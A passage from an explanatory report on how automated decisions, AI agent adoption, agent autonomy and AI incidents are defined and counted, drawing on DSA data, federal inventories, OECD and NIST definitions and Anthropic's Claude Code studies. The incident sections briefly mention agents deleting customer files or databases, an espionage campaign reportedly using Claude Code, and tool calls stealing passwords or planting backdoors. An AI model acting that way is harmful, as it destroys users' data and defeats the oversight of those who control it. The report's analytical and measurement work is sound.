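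Meta's reading has a large effect on the totals. TikTok made about 154 million fully automated decisions, which account for 24% of the statements from all eight platforms. Facebook and Instagram together filed 237 million statements. If Meta relabelled 90% of those as fully automated, the fully automated share for the eight platforms would rise by 34 percentage points without any change in how Meta moderates content.

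In the 2023 study, X's transparency report attributed 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of its actions on accounts to automated means, but none of X's database entries mentioned automation. In the newer data, X still marks nearly everything as non-automated while recording practically all decisions on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this combination implausible. X also files statements only about illegal content. Its transparency report lists almost 21 million other actions that it took on its own initiative, compared with about 220,000 statements in the database, so even correct labels would describe only a small part of X's moderation.

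The overall figure of 43% also depends on how many statements each platform files. In the first 100 days, Google Shopping filed more than a billion statements, or 68% of the database. *Automated Transparency* (2024), which examined 131 million statements from November 2023, found that Google Shopping made most or all of its decisions fully automatically. If Google Shopping changes how many product listings it blocks, the overall percentage can change even if no social network changes anything.

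The EU introduced standard templates for the transparency reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to match. This made the files easier to compare, but Trujillo and colleagues still found platforms interpreting "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" differently, and they called for more explicit definitions. They also caution that when a platform's report and its database entries disagree, the mismatch doesn't show which is right. For now, the database is good evidence of how each platform describes its moderation, but it can't reliably show which platform automates the most.

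### High-impact uses in the US government

The US federal inventory instead counts "use cases", each of which is one purpose for which an agency uses AI. OMB published the 2025 inventory in April 2026. It lists 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

Each agency decides which of its uses are high-impact. The FBI listed 50 use cases and designated nine of them (18%) high-impact, including facial recognition, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. FedScoop found that agencies differ substantially in how many high-impact uses they disclose. Part of the difference must come from their work, since a police agency makes more decisions about people's liberty than a space agency does. But a high-impact use must meet minimum risk-management requirements,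 so an agency has a practical reason to conclude that an output only informs a decision and is not a principal basis for it.

That conclusion can also remove a system from the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify certain uses of off-the-shelf commercial software instead of reporting each one, unless the use is high-impact. Suppose two agencies buy the same popular hiring tool. One treats its score as a principal basis for rejecting applicants and reports a high-impact use. The other treats the score as one of many pieces of information, and may only have to certify that it uses this kind of software. The inventory would then have an individual entry for the first agency's use but not for the second's.

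The headline growth is also hard to interpret. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also counts more than 3,600 use cases but reports growth of 69%, which implies about 2,130 in 2024 instead of 1,757. It counts 41 agencies instead of 56, perhaps because some responding agencies had nothing to list individually. When FedScoop asked Brookings analyst Valerie Wirtschafter whether the rise came from better reporting or more AI, she said, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's inventory had grown especially fast.

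A listed use does not have to be in operation. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 had reached deployment or a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Treating every entry as a working system would therefore overstate the number of such systems by a factor of about two. The inventory is also incomplete. The Justice Department withheld some information, and Brookings notes that the inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme.

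City governments have similar difficulties. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and its 2026 report listed a record number, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The increase may reflect wider use, more diligent reporting or both.

### Narrow tests and token review

There is a good case for a narrow test like "solely automated". It singles out decisions for which no person takes responsibility, where an applicant has nobody to ask for reasons and nobody could have noticed an obvious mistake. The GDPR's right to human intervention also suits these cases, because it is much more valuable to someone rejected by software alone than to someone whose application a manager has already read and turned down.

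A broader test has drawbacks. If any influence from software were enough, an employer that sorted applications by date or searched them for a required licence might have to treat every hire as an automated decision. Notices would become so common that applicants would ignore them, and decisions made with no human judgment would be hard to find among the rest.

The objection to a narrow test is that it encourages token review. Under a literal reading of "solely", the employer with 8,000 recommended rejections only needs someone to click on each one. That takes about 11 hours at five seconds per click, while reading each application for five minutes would take 667 hours. If both satisfy the law, most employers will be tempted to choose the faster option.

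Token review may leave applicants worse off, because they lose the rights that come with an automated decision even though the reviewer never opens their application. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises treating a system as autonomous where operators rely heavily on it. This would close the loophole, as would the New York and federal tests if someone checked how they were applied. All three require evidence of how much people rely on the software, and that evidence now comes mostly from the organisation that would benefit most from a favourable finding.

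A better count would keep the narrow category of solely automated decisions but require organisations to show that their human review justifies placing a decision outside it. They could record whether the reviewer opened the application, how long the review took and how often the reviewer reached a different result from the tool. The last figure is ambiguous by itself. If recruiters overturn four of 8,000 rejections, they may be approving the rest without checking them, or the tool may be very accurate. Research on people who monitor reliable machines gives some reason to suspect that the recruiters aren't checking.

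An employer could test whether recruiters check the tool's rejections by secretly adding 50 applications from clearly qualified candidates and giving them falsely low scores. If the recruiters approve 48 of the 50 rejections, the tool is making the decisions, and its rejections belong in the count of automated decisions.

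## AI agents: what deployment figures include

A seller will probably call a hiring tool an AI agent if it searches for candidates, writes to them and books their interviews. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) surveyed eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Anyone who counts agents, or the companies using them, therefore has to choose a definition or leave the choice to survey respondents.

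### Definitions without a minimum

The OECD and the EU's AI Act both define AI systems as varying in their levels of autonomy. The Act requires little autonomy, according to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). A system that produces an output by itself from data someone typed in has enough, and the autonomy requirement excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. The guidelines give a spam filter as an example of an AI system. The Act excludes ordinary software through a separate requirement that the system infer how to generate its outputs, instead of only following rules that people wrote.

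ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals. A thermostat could arguably qualify. The standard defines autonomy much more strictly, requiring that a system be able to change its own goals or intended domain of use without outside control or oversight. A driverless taxi can't decide to start working in another city, so under this definition it is highly automated but not autonomous. Two compilers could therefore use the same standard and report very different totals, with one counting nearly every system as an agent and the other counting almost none as autonomous.

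The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) comes closer to everyday usage by describing agentic AI as systems that act autonomously with limited human interaction, particularly without step-by-step instructions, to fulfil goals instead of isolated tasks. This excludes the spam filter, but the EDPS doesn't specify how limited the interaction must be, and the same request can be a task or a goal. "Book me a flight" sounds like a task, but the software may have to compare airlines, check a calendar and pay. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) use the EDPS description and conclude that the features that distinguish agents from other AI are much more pronounced in agents but not strictly unique to them.

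Readers of the EDPS description also disagree about whether a single agent counts as "agentic AI". Pustozerova and colleagues treat "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as the same thing. Osmond and Jego read the EDPS as reserving "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents. They call this technically inaccurate because one model with tools can pursue goals by itself.

Two definitions from 2026 differ on whether "AI agent" and "agentic AI" mean the same thing. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them "with a degree of autonomy", using tools where necessary. It describes agentic AI as generally consisting of several coordinated agents that divide up work and pursue complex objectives over long periods. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial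 Intelligence Agents*, from the US standards agency NIST, treats the two terms as synonyms. It defines agent systems as consisting of at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools for taking a range of discretionary actions.

Suppose a company runs 100 separate coding agents and two coordinated teams of agents. If each team counts as one system, the company has 102 agentic AI systems in NIST's terms and two in the OECD's.

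| System | AI system (EU AI Act) | AI agent (OECD) | AI agent (NIST) | Agentic AI (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained spam filter | Yes | Arguably | No | No |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| One coding agent that edits files | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordinated agents running a long project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NIST's wording distinguishes agents from spam filters by their components, not by how much they do without a person. NIST notes that agent systems "can be deployed with little to no human oversight", but its wording does not require this. The notice was a request for comments on security, not a standard, and it was further limited to agents that can make persistent changes outside themselves. An agent that reads websites for an hour and then shows its user a summary might be outside that scope.

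The lack of a minimum level of autonomy extends beyond two or three definitions. OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, published in February 2026, reviewed 18 sources. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, and most definitions mentioned autonomy. However, a definition can mention autonomy without saying how much of it an agent needs.

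### Grading agents by what the user does

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define five levels of autonomy by what an agent's user does, which avoids the question of what an agent is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* illustrates the levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer throughout. At each level, the agent gets the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release.

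| Level | User's role | How the research proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work on the plan and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences. The user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. |
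| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its logs and switch it off. |

The scale measures the autonomy an agent is designed to have, separately from its ability. A very capable agent is at a low level if it has to consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations in the background all day may be at a high level.

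Even at Level 5, a user who reads the logs and has an off-switch still supervises the agent and is on the loop, though they can't correct its course. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels but describes the Level 5 user as able only to monitor. Without the off-switch, that user could not prevent harm, and any supervision would be nominal.

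Feng and colleagues also propose a way to test an agent's level. The tester first runs the agent without help, then allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least human involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks alone, 75% with approvals and 92% with consultation. It is at Level 3 if the chosen rate is 90% and at Level 4 if the chosen rate is 70%, so a tester who chooses a lower rate can classify the same agent as more autonomous.

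The test is also hard to reconcile with the idea that autonomy is a design choice. If a developer installs a better model and changes nothing else, the agent may need less help and move up a level. The results would then partly measure ability, which the scale was supposed to keep separate from autonomy.

### One coding assistant under two settings

Claude Code can move between levels of autonomy without any change to the software. Suppose a programmer asks it to repair a broken login page. Under the default setting, it suggests an edit and waits for approval, then asks again before running the tests. With full automatic approval, it can edit the file, run the tests, and find and repair another fault while the programmer is away.

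The first setting, in which Claude Code waits for approval before each step, is hard to place on Feng's scale. It is closer to Level 1 than to Level 4, although Claude Code does more of the planning than a Level 1 agent would. The user at Level 4 is called an approver, but the agent asks only about obstacles and important actions.

The second setting is at Level 3 or 4, depending on why the agent stops. Anthropic examined 500,000 completed turns, each lasting from when Claude starts working to when it stops. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason (35% of these stops) was to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is Level 3 behaviour. In another 12%, Claude requested missing credentials or access, as a Level 4 agent would. These figures cover all interactive sessions, not just those with automatic approval. Neither setting reaches Level 5, because the user can interrupt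 and redirect the work.

The OECD paper's four levels of "action autonomy", as PPC Land describes them, fit this case better. At the first level, the system only makes recommendations. At the second, it acts if a person approves; at the third, it acts unless a person stops it; and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement. Claude Code is at the second level by default. With automatic approval, it is at the third while the programmer is watching and arguably at the fourth once they leave. The move from the third to the fourth is a change in observed autonomy, since the settings stay the same.

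A list of products would contain one entry for Claude Code in all of these cases. A count of sessions would show these differences, but it could also change when no individual user behaves differently. Anthropic's most experienced users fully automated approval about twice as often as newer ones. If 500 sessions come from new users who fully automate approval 20% of the time, and 500 from experienced users who do so 40% of the time, the combined rate is 30%. Adding another 1,000 sessions from new users lowers the rate to 25%. Something similar may have happened between January and mid-February 2026, when Claude Code's user base doubled.

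### What the adoption figures count

The best-known American figure on business use of AI comes from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey and covers AI of any kind, not just agents. In August 2025, the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. It gave "virtual agents" as one example of AI, alongside machine learning and voice recognition, so a firm using an agent and a firm using a speech-to-text program both counted as AI users.

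*The state of AI in 2025*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, asked about agents, which it described as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow. Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, defined agents in its developer survey as autonomous software that "can operate with minimal to no direct human intervention". *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, catalogues products selected for their agency, impact and public availability.

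| Figure | What qualifies | Sample and date | Counting unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Any AI used in production in the past two weeks | About 1.2 million firms, surveyed in rotation; August 2025 | Firm | Almost 10% |
| McKinsey | Experimenting with agents, or scaling them somewhere in the organisation | 1,993 respondents in 105 countries; June and July 2025 | Organisation, as one respondent described it | 39% experimenting, 23% scaling |
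| Stack Overflow | Using agents at work, or planning to | More than 49,000 responses from 177 countries; 2025 | Developer | About half |
| AI Agent Index | Prominent agents that the public can obtain | Products available at the end of 2025 | Product | 30 |

The Census Bureau counted any kind of AI and McKinsey counted only agents, so the bureau's figure would be higher if everything else were equal. Instead it was 10%, compared with McKinsey's 62%, so the difference in definitions does not explain the gap.

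The other choices have to account for the difference. McKinsey counted a firm even if it had only a pilot project in one department, while the bureau required recent use in producing goods or services, which could exclude a firm that used AI only for its accounts. The bureau also gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank when it calculates the share of firms using AI. If 4% of an economy's 900 small firms and 64% of its 100 large firms used agents, 10% of all firms would use them, but a survey of equal numbers of small and large firms would find 34%.

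McKinsey's results also depend on whether they are reported for whole organisations or for single business functions. Although 23% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents somewhere, no more than 10% said so for any one function, such as marketing or IT. An organisation counts in the first figure even if it is scaling agents in only one function.

Definitions matter more in the Stack Overflow survey. In its published results, 38% of respondents had no plans to adopt agents and about 14% used AI only as a copilot or for autocomplete. A programmer who approves each of Claude Code's edits could reasonably report either using agents or using AI only as a copilot. Claude Code is an agent by almost any of the definitions above, but this programmer may not think that it operates with "minimal to no direct human intervention". The "about half" figure also combines the 31% of respondents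 who already used agents with those who only planned to.

The AI Agent Index can't be used to tell whether agents are becoming more common. Its first edition listed 67 systems. The 2025 edition lists a sample of 30 because the compilers narrowed the selection to prominent products and documented each one in more detail. The index is useful for comparing what developers disclose.

The OECD paper also includes a figure for software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The number of repositories there that used agent frameworks increased by 920% between early 2023 and mid-2025, to about ten times the original number. The figure comes from SuperAGI, which makes agent software. The starting number was small because frameworks like AutoGPT were only just appearing in early 2023. An abandoned repository also counts the same as one that a bank depends on.

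All of these figures are at least a year old. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic reported that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Current adoption is therefore probably well above the survey results, though adoption among firms may not have doubled.

### Agent washing

Sellers have a reason to use the word "agent" broadly. In June 2025 Gartner, a research company that advises technology buyers, described "agent washing" as rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and older automation software as agents when they lack substantial agentic abilities. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine.

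Gartner's count of 130 genuine vendors is an analyst firm's estimate that others can't reproduce, because the announcement didn't name the companies or publish the test they had passed. It also didn't give an exact total, so the genuine share would be 6.5% if there were 2,000 vendors but only 2.6% if there were 5,000. Gartner also sells advice on choosing suppliers, which is more valuable when many vendors misrepresent their products.

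Most definitions of an agent require so little that the relabeling of existing products is plausible, and it affects surveys as well as lists of products. A manager whose customer-service chatbot was renamed an "AI agent" in last month's update may truthfully tell a survey that the company now uses agents. Reported adoption then rises even though the chatbot does exactly what it did before.

Regulation could have the opposite effect. If agents had to meet requirements that assistants did not, the same vendor might call its product an assistant, much as a carmaker can keep a capable driving system classified as Level 2 by telling drivers to supervise it.

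### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, counted agents' actions rather than their buyers. It defined an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, a broader definition than the one in the company's guidance for developers. *Defining AI Agents* quotes that guidance as describing systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The broader definition made agents easier to find in the company's records, but it also included programs where a person had fixed every step in advance and the model only filled in the details.

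The data came from Claude Code and from a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers who build their own products on Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only individual actions in the customer sample.

Anthropic used turn length as its main proxy for autonomy in Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The median stayed close to 45 seconds. Anthropic's summary that Claude Code was "working autonomously for longer" is therefore true of the longest turns but not of typical ones.

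Turn length is also a rough proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes sooner but is no less autonomous. Anthropic introduced a mode that generates output 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the turn consisted entirely of generating output. Splitting the work among several agents also shortens turns, although it arguably increases autonomy.

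A second proxy was how often people stepped in. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that staff intervened less because Claude needed less correction, rather than because they had stopped paying attention. However, Anthropic's employees are not typical users.

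Anthropic infers from these results that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest turns, which last about 42 minutes, with an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The estimate comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The comparison only weakly supports the inference, and Anthropic itself cautions that the two measures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a human would need, not the time the model takes. If Claude can do five hours of human work in ten minutes, a ten-minute turn may already give it as much autonomy as it can handle.

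Anthropic had Claude score each tool call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. A count of highly autonomous actions would therefore include sending the reminders but omit moving the chemicals, which had the higher risk score. The scores are useful for comparing groups, but Anthropic did not define what a 7 means in absolute terms.

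The study found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, but in only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. Anthropic also suspects that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, do more of the complex tasks, but it could not check this for customers' own products.

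About 8,000 of the sampled actions (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but Anthropic could not always tell whether they had happened. Some of the riskiest groups of actions involved stealing passwords or planting backdoors in software, and the company believes many of these were security tests. It also could not confirm that the financial trades Claude ordered went through. The study is thus good evidence of the instructions Claude received from customers' software, but weaker evidence of their effects.

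This approach has a clear advantage over the surveys because it doesn't rely on people to decide whether they "used agents". But it covers one company's models over a few months and cannot show how many firms have agents. Anthropic's later study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reported that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That average measures how long people use the tool, not how autonomously it works, so a programmer who approves every edit for 20 hours counts the same as one who approves none.

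### How broad a definition should be

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition that includes supervised agents, whose users take part in every step, and does not treat "agent" as a yes-or-no category. The paper identifies 12 ways in which interactions between people and agents fail, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. At high autonomy the failures took different forms, and some affected people who had never used the agent. A researcher who collected only high-autonomy cases could not have made this comparison, and might have attributed to high autonomy problems that supervised agents also have.

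A broad definition of "agent" is also harder for companies to evade. If only unsupervised systems counted as agents, a company could keep its product out of the statistics by requiring approval by default, even if many customers immediately turned that requirement off.

Osmond and Jego prefer a narrower definition. They argue that existing definitions cover systems with no distinctive agentic risk and fail to address the engineering decisions that matter, such as which databases an agent can alter. In their view, a program becomes an agent when its developer gives the model tools and puts it in a loop, so that it acts, observes the result and acts again. They do not see autonomy as a sliding scale. By their definition, an older, smaller model with the loop and permission to change a database has a lot of agency, even though a powerful chatbot without the loop has none.

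Requiring a loop and tools would be a practical inclusion rule, because an inspector could look for both in the code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* similarly argues for code inspection, which avoids the cost and risk of running the agent. The rule would also exclude many of the renamed chatbots that Gartner complains about.

But the rule can't replace a scale of autonomy. Claude Code runs in a loop whether or not the user has to approve each edit, so the rule treats the two settings alike, although they expose the user to very different risks. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition requires an agent to work "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". Whether intervention is minimal is again a question of degree, and Claude Code's default setting might well fail that requirement.

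Statisticians could count every system in which a model uses tools in a loop, then record how each agent was configured and whether a person was present. The OECD has suggested that future classifications distinguish agents by their level of autonomy, among other features. The records needed for this are difficult to get. Anthropic can see the approval settings in Claude Code, but much of the information about agents its customers have built would have to come from the customers.

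## Agent incidents: how databases decide

When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, its developer may have a log of every command and know which approvals the user had switched off, but the public usually has only a news story. Published counts of agent incidents come mostly from databases built on such stories, so whoever records how autonomous the agent was often has to infer it from a few sentences. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) consider public data insufficient for understanding these incidents, since it leaves out sensitive evidence such as the agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting.

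Three databases supply much of the data for AI incident statistics. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The OECD runs the third, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort entries.

### What counts as an incident

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that an AI incident must involve actual harm, direct or indirect, to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

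*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. One example is Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which would have caused harm in slightly different circumstances. The database counts this as an incident, but it would be a hazard under the OECD's wording. The editors use a separate category, "issues", for harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

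The word "alleged" also matters because entries in the AI Incident Database are publicly documented allegations, and the editors do not independently adjudicate every factual claim (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*).

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC's definition covers sudden events that become public and cause "or potentially" cause harm. The repository also collects controversies and includes algorithms and automation that may not be AI.

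Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a live customer database and an engineer cancels the command in time. If the press reports it, the AI Incident Database would list it as an incident, AIAAIC could do the same, and the OECD should list it as a hazard. Whether the event appears in a chart of "AI incidents" then depends on which database the chart uses and, if it uses the OECD's, whether it includes hazards.

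### How the OECD monitor sorts the news

The monitor starts from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into events. Roughly 1,000 of these events a day have AI-related tags. A small language model discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and a larger model classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.

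The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if the models classify two of its three articles as describing a hazard. The label can therefore depend on how journalists wrote the story and how many outlets ran each version, even though whether anyone suffered harm is a question of fact.

The OECD's description of the method puts the monitor's output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another, or about 3,650 and 10,950 a year. Even at the lower rate, the monitor adds more entries in a year than the AI Incident Database had in total in June 2026.

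The method also changed in November 2024, when language models replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD is relabelling earlier events to match, and until it finishes, a trend that crosses that date may partly reflect the new classifier. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and describes their rising and falling shares of media coverage. It is safer to interpret the data as showing changes in coverage than changes in harm.

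| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what enters | Human editors | Human editors | Language models |
| Near misses | Included as incidents | Included | Included as hazards |
| Size or pace | 1,505 records in June 2026 | 2,249 records in June 2026 | 10 or 30 entries a day |
| Autonomy | Optional label on some records | No field | Not among the listed fields |

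### One event or many

The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event under one incident and counts only the incident. Its *Agentic AI system* page, which gathers incidents implicating agents, lists a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-linked group reportedly used Claude Code. The campaign counts as one incident, although it has 34 reports and such a campaign may have many victims.

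Repeated failures of the same system are harder to count. Paeth and colleagues describe car crashes that an investigation may group together because the reports contain no technical details to distinguish them. One incident in the database is a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, while other incidents are single crashes. NHTSA's files would have a separate report for each crash, so an analyst comparing the two sources could find a large difference due entirely to how each one groups crashes.

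The editors have proposed calling a repeat an "incident variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known incident. This suits chatbots, which can make the same mistake for thousands of users. But if 1,000 people lose files to one faulty update of an agent, a database that lists one incident and 999 variants will have the same incident count as if one person had lost files. Sidhu and colleagues list whether to count one incident or many among the field's unsolved problems.

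The OECD monitor has trouble linking articles about the same incident when they are published far apart. For each new event, software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model checks whether any of them describe the same event. But the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. If an agent wipes a company's records in March and the company sues in June, the monitor may count two events.

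Combining databases creates duplicates as well. Wang and colleagues took 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 from the AI Incident Database whose titles contained the word "agent". Six were in both, leaving 30 distinct incidents. Adding the two lists without removing duplicates would have given 36, and using just one would have missed at least ten.

### CSET's levels run the other way

None of the three databases requires an editor to record how autonomously a system was acting. The AI Incident Database does host optional labels from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* sets out three levels:

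| CSET level | The person's role at the time | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nobody oversees the system while it operates | Out of the loop |
| Level 2 | Someone actively watches and can override it in real time | On the loop |
| Level 3 | Someone receives suggestions and chooses whether to follow them | In the loop |

CSET's Level 1 is the most autonomous, whereas SAE's levels for cars rise with automation. A driverless taxi at SAE Level 4 would be at CSET Level 1. Tesla's Autopilot, when the driver supervises it properly, is Level 2 on both scales, but only by coincidence. Merging the two sets of labels into a single "autonomy level" column would rank the driverless taxi below a program that only offers advice.

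The scales also measure different things. CSET's annotators assess observed autonomy, meaning how autonomously the technology operated at the time of the incident. If the Tesla driver falls asleep, the car stays at SAE Level 2, but nobody is actively watching it, so CSET's wording points to Level 1.

CSET's labels would be a good basis for counting unsupervised incidents if every record had one. Paeth and colleagues report that in 2024 only 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents had CSET classifications. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any classification scheme to the whole database. Two CSET annotators label each incident independently before a peer review, but Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators without eliminating it.

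CSET's definition of harm can also narrow a count. It requires a link between an AI system's behaviour and a harm that an identifiable entity experienced. Of 28 labelled incidents in transport and storage, 21 met that definition, so a researcher who applies it excludes a quarter of them before considering autonomy.

### The "agentic incidents" beside the OECD total

Pustozerova and colleagues chart agentic incidents beside the total number of incidents in the OECD monitor. They conclude that a large fraction of all AI incidents involve large language models and agentic AI. For the agentic series, however, they relied on a different dataset, Guilherme Jr's *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* (2026).

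Guilherme Jr's dataset accepts four kinds of entry:

- real-world attacks, breaches or misuse involving generative or agentic AI
- publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in AI software
- attacks that researchers have credibly demonstrated
- findings from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail

By June 2026, Guilherme Jr's dataset had reached 7,725 "real-world and research" incidents. Only the real-world kind requires anything to have happened outside a test. The dataset draws on the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, but also on software vulnerability lists. It also has an entry for each probe in garak, a tool that tests language models for weaknesses, and these entries describe types of test rather than events.

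To avoid duplicates, the software that builds the dataset looks first for entries that share a vulnerability number, then a source number, then a web address. If it finds none of these, it merges entries with similar titles dated within a year of each other. This should catch many repeats, but it could also merge separate incidents with similar headlines, such as two agents deleting two companies' databases in the same year.

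The summary of the dataset's fields includes severity, type of attack and codes from OWASP, a software-security organisation, for ten kinds of risk from agents. It lists no field for autonomy. An OWASP code can show that an attack misused an agent's tools, but not whether a person approved the action.

The chart by Pustozerova and colleagues is therefore weak evidence for the share of incidents that involve agents. Suppose the monitor has 1,000 events in a year and 50 involve agents. If the other dataset adds 150 vulnerabilities and laboratory attacks, a chart would show 200 agentic incidents beside 1,000 in total. That looks like 20%, but the share within the monitor is 5%. They could have avoided this by using only the entries from the monitor, but their caption does not mention doing so. The dataset also leans towards security, so an agent that deletes files by accident, without an attacker,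 fits none of the four kinds neatly.

### From 3,754 records to 242

Wang and colleagues, whose broad definition of an agent includes supervised ones, made their selection by hand and documented each step. They combined all 3,754 records that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database held on 17 June 2026. Since many reports about agents don't use the word, they searched in three ways:

- They checked more than 400 product names from AIAAIC against their definition, found 98 agents, and retrieved the associated incidents.
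- They took every incident that the databases had tagged "agentic".
- They searched titles for "agent" and "bot".

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All records | | 3,754 |
| Found by the searches | 2,775 | 979 |
| Duplicates removed | 29 | 950 |
| Not an agent | 135 | 815 |
| No actual failure or harm | 52 | 763 |
| Failure did not arise between the agent and people | 68 | 695 |

The 135 records in the "not an agent" group included speculative systems, marketing claims and research on systems nobody had deployed. The 68 in the last group concerned matters such as disputes over training data. Two of the researchers independently screened the same 50 candidates to check the rules. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.85, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

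The team then sampled 280 of the 2,775 records that the searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 228 of the 2,775 would belong (this report's extrapolation, not Wang and colleagues'). Given sampling error, the number could plausibly be from about 150 to 330, and a few of those records might duplicate each other. Adding 228 would bring the total to 923, which would mean the searches found about three-quarters of the qualifying incidents.

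This gap mattered little for their purpose of classifying failures, because none of the 23 missed cases required a new category. It matters much more for anyone who wants to cite 695 as the number of agent incidents.

The 695 also include many events that few people would associate with agents. The low-autonomy cases include ChatGPT inventing newspaper articles, an Alexa speaker playing loud music at two in the morning, and an Apple notification announcing the winner of a darts championship before the final. A narrower definition, such as NIST's, would probably remove a large share of them.

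### How Wang's team judged autonomy

The databases had no autonomy field, so Wang and colleagues classified each incident as low or high autonomy. Autonomy is low if the user directs or shares the work and is involved in each contribution the agent makes. It is high if the agent takes the lead and the user only delegates the task, approves proposals or observes the results. They coded 453 incidents as low and 242 (35%) as high.

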